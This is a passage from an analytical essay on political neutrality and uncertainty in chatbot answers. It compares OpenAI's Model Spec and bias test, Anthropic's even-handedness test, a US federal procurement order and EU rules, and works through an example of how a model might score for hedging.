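Some critics go further and argue that full neutrality is impossible. They are probably right, because someone has to choose which studies to mention and whether to begin with the raises or the lost jobs. OpenAI doesn't aim for complete neutrality either. It wants its models to generally take no stance on euthanasia but to state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Drawing that line requires a moral judgement, even if few people will object to it. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity showed some bias under its own grading.

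A chatbot can make its answers less slanted by applying the same standard of evidence to claims that help either side, describing each side in terms its supporters would accept, and attributing opinions to the people who hold them. An auditor can check whether it does these things. Equal treatment may still move users toward one side, because the evidence on a particular claim can favour that side. The chatbot could correct for this only by misreporting the evidence.

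Refusing to answer would avoid many of these problems, but it might send people to worse sources. OpenAI also rejects refusal, arguing that declining to discuss a polarizing topic is itself an agenda and implicitly endorses the status quo. Both arguments are plausible, though there is little evidence on where people go after a refusal. People who turn to a search engine may lose little, since Luettgau and colleagues found that people learned about as much from search as from chatbots, but those who turn to a less careful chatbot may lose more. A chatbot can avoid most of this loss by explaining the evidence on the minimum wage without giving a verdict. Hills's argument about moral understanding also favours this approach.

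### What developers and governments ask for

Developers' standards for political answers cover neutrality in some detail and uncertainty much less. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behavior. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a separate test that OpenAI runs, and *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) presents Anthropic's own test of Claude. A US government order of July 23, 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets conditions for models that federal agencies buy.

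| Standard | What it asks on uncertainty | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Express doubt, normally in words, when it should affect what the user does | Expert disagreement as a cause of doubt; a numerical target for calibration |
| OpenAI's bias test | Nothing directly | Whether claims are accurate and confidence fits the evidence |
| Anthropic's even-handedness test | Credit for caveats that acknowledge the other side | Whether the caveats fit the evidence |
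| US federal order | Acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory | How to measure whether a model does so |

The Model Spec is the most detailed of these on uncertainty. It lists several causes of doubt, including outdated information, gaps in the model's knowledge and the unpredictability of the future. It omits disagreement among experts, which is a major cause of doubt about the minimum wage. On questions of opinion, the model should present its response as subjective instead of uncertain. That distinction is sensible and fits the last paragraph of the split answer well. The instruction to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them fits the split answer less well, because it might lead a model to leave out the CBO's two-thirds figure.

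OpenAI also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is reasonable but doesn't determine when to hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects to score

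$$2p-2(1-p)=4p-2$$

if it answers confidently, and

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

if it hedges. The confident answer scores higher whenever *p* is above 50%, and below that the model does best to say nothing. Hedging is never the best choice. If a confident wrong answer costs 6 points instead of 2, hedging is best when *p* is between 50% and 83%. On a political question, a high cost for confident errors seems right, since users are unlikely to find out about them.

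Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can change the defaults. In one example that OpenAI approves, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so without mentioning the instruction. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It is stricter about ChatGPT, where outside customization must not introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. In other products, a confident political answer may reflect the developer's instructions more than the evidence. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes a December 2025 update that added principles for users aged 13 to 17.

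To test its models for bias, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the models' answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones. Neutral and slightly slanted questions caused little bias, and emotionally charged ones caused a moderate amount, with charged liberal questions causing the most.

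None of the five faults concerns accuracy or calibration. The uniformly hedged answer about the minimum wage would probably pass the test easily, since it mentions both sides, offers no opinion and doesn't refuse. A balanced answer that presented the CBO's 1.3 million as a certainty might pass too. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses aren't about politics. If one response in a hundred were political, the rate among political responses could be as high as 1%. The test also leaves out answers that rely on web search, which a user asking about current policy may well receive.

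Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite political sides, and compares the quality of the two answers. This is a good way to detect unequal effort. But a model that overclaimed equally for both sides could still look even-handed, and one that added a caveat to every answer could get credit for acknowledging opposing views. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and warns that even-handedness doesn't justify false balance. The test doesn't measure whether Claude follows that instruction on political questions.

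The federal order requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Its wording on uncertainty is better than its title suggests, because it singles out incomplete and contradictory information, and the models in Peters and colleagues' audit did worst on contradictory evidence. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into contracts and to obtain documentation from vendors. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a Reuters report, published the same day as the guidance, that vendors would have to measure political bias. A vendor could presumably satisfy that requirement with a test like OpenAI's, which doesn't check uncertainty.

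The order's account of neutrality is also lopsided, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma but gives no example from the right. A vendor that wants to keep a federal contract might therefore worry more about a left-wing slant than a right-wing one. The rules cover only what the government buys, so they don't directly apply to the chatbot a voter uses at home, but they could still affect it if the company doesn't want to maintain two versions.

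European law goes further in principle. According to Peters and colleagues, the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act require assessments of AI applications that influence elections, but no standard audit exists. Their benchmark is one candidate. Unlike the American companies' bias tests, it measures whether a model's certainty fits the evidence. It covers only political parties' positions, so it wouldn't yet detect a chatbot that overstated what economists know about the minimum wage.
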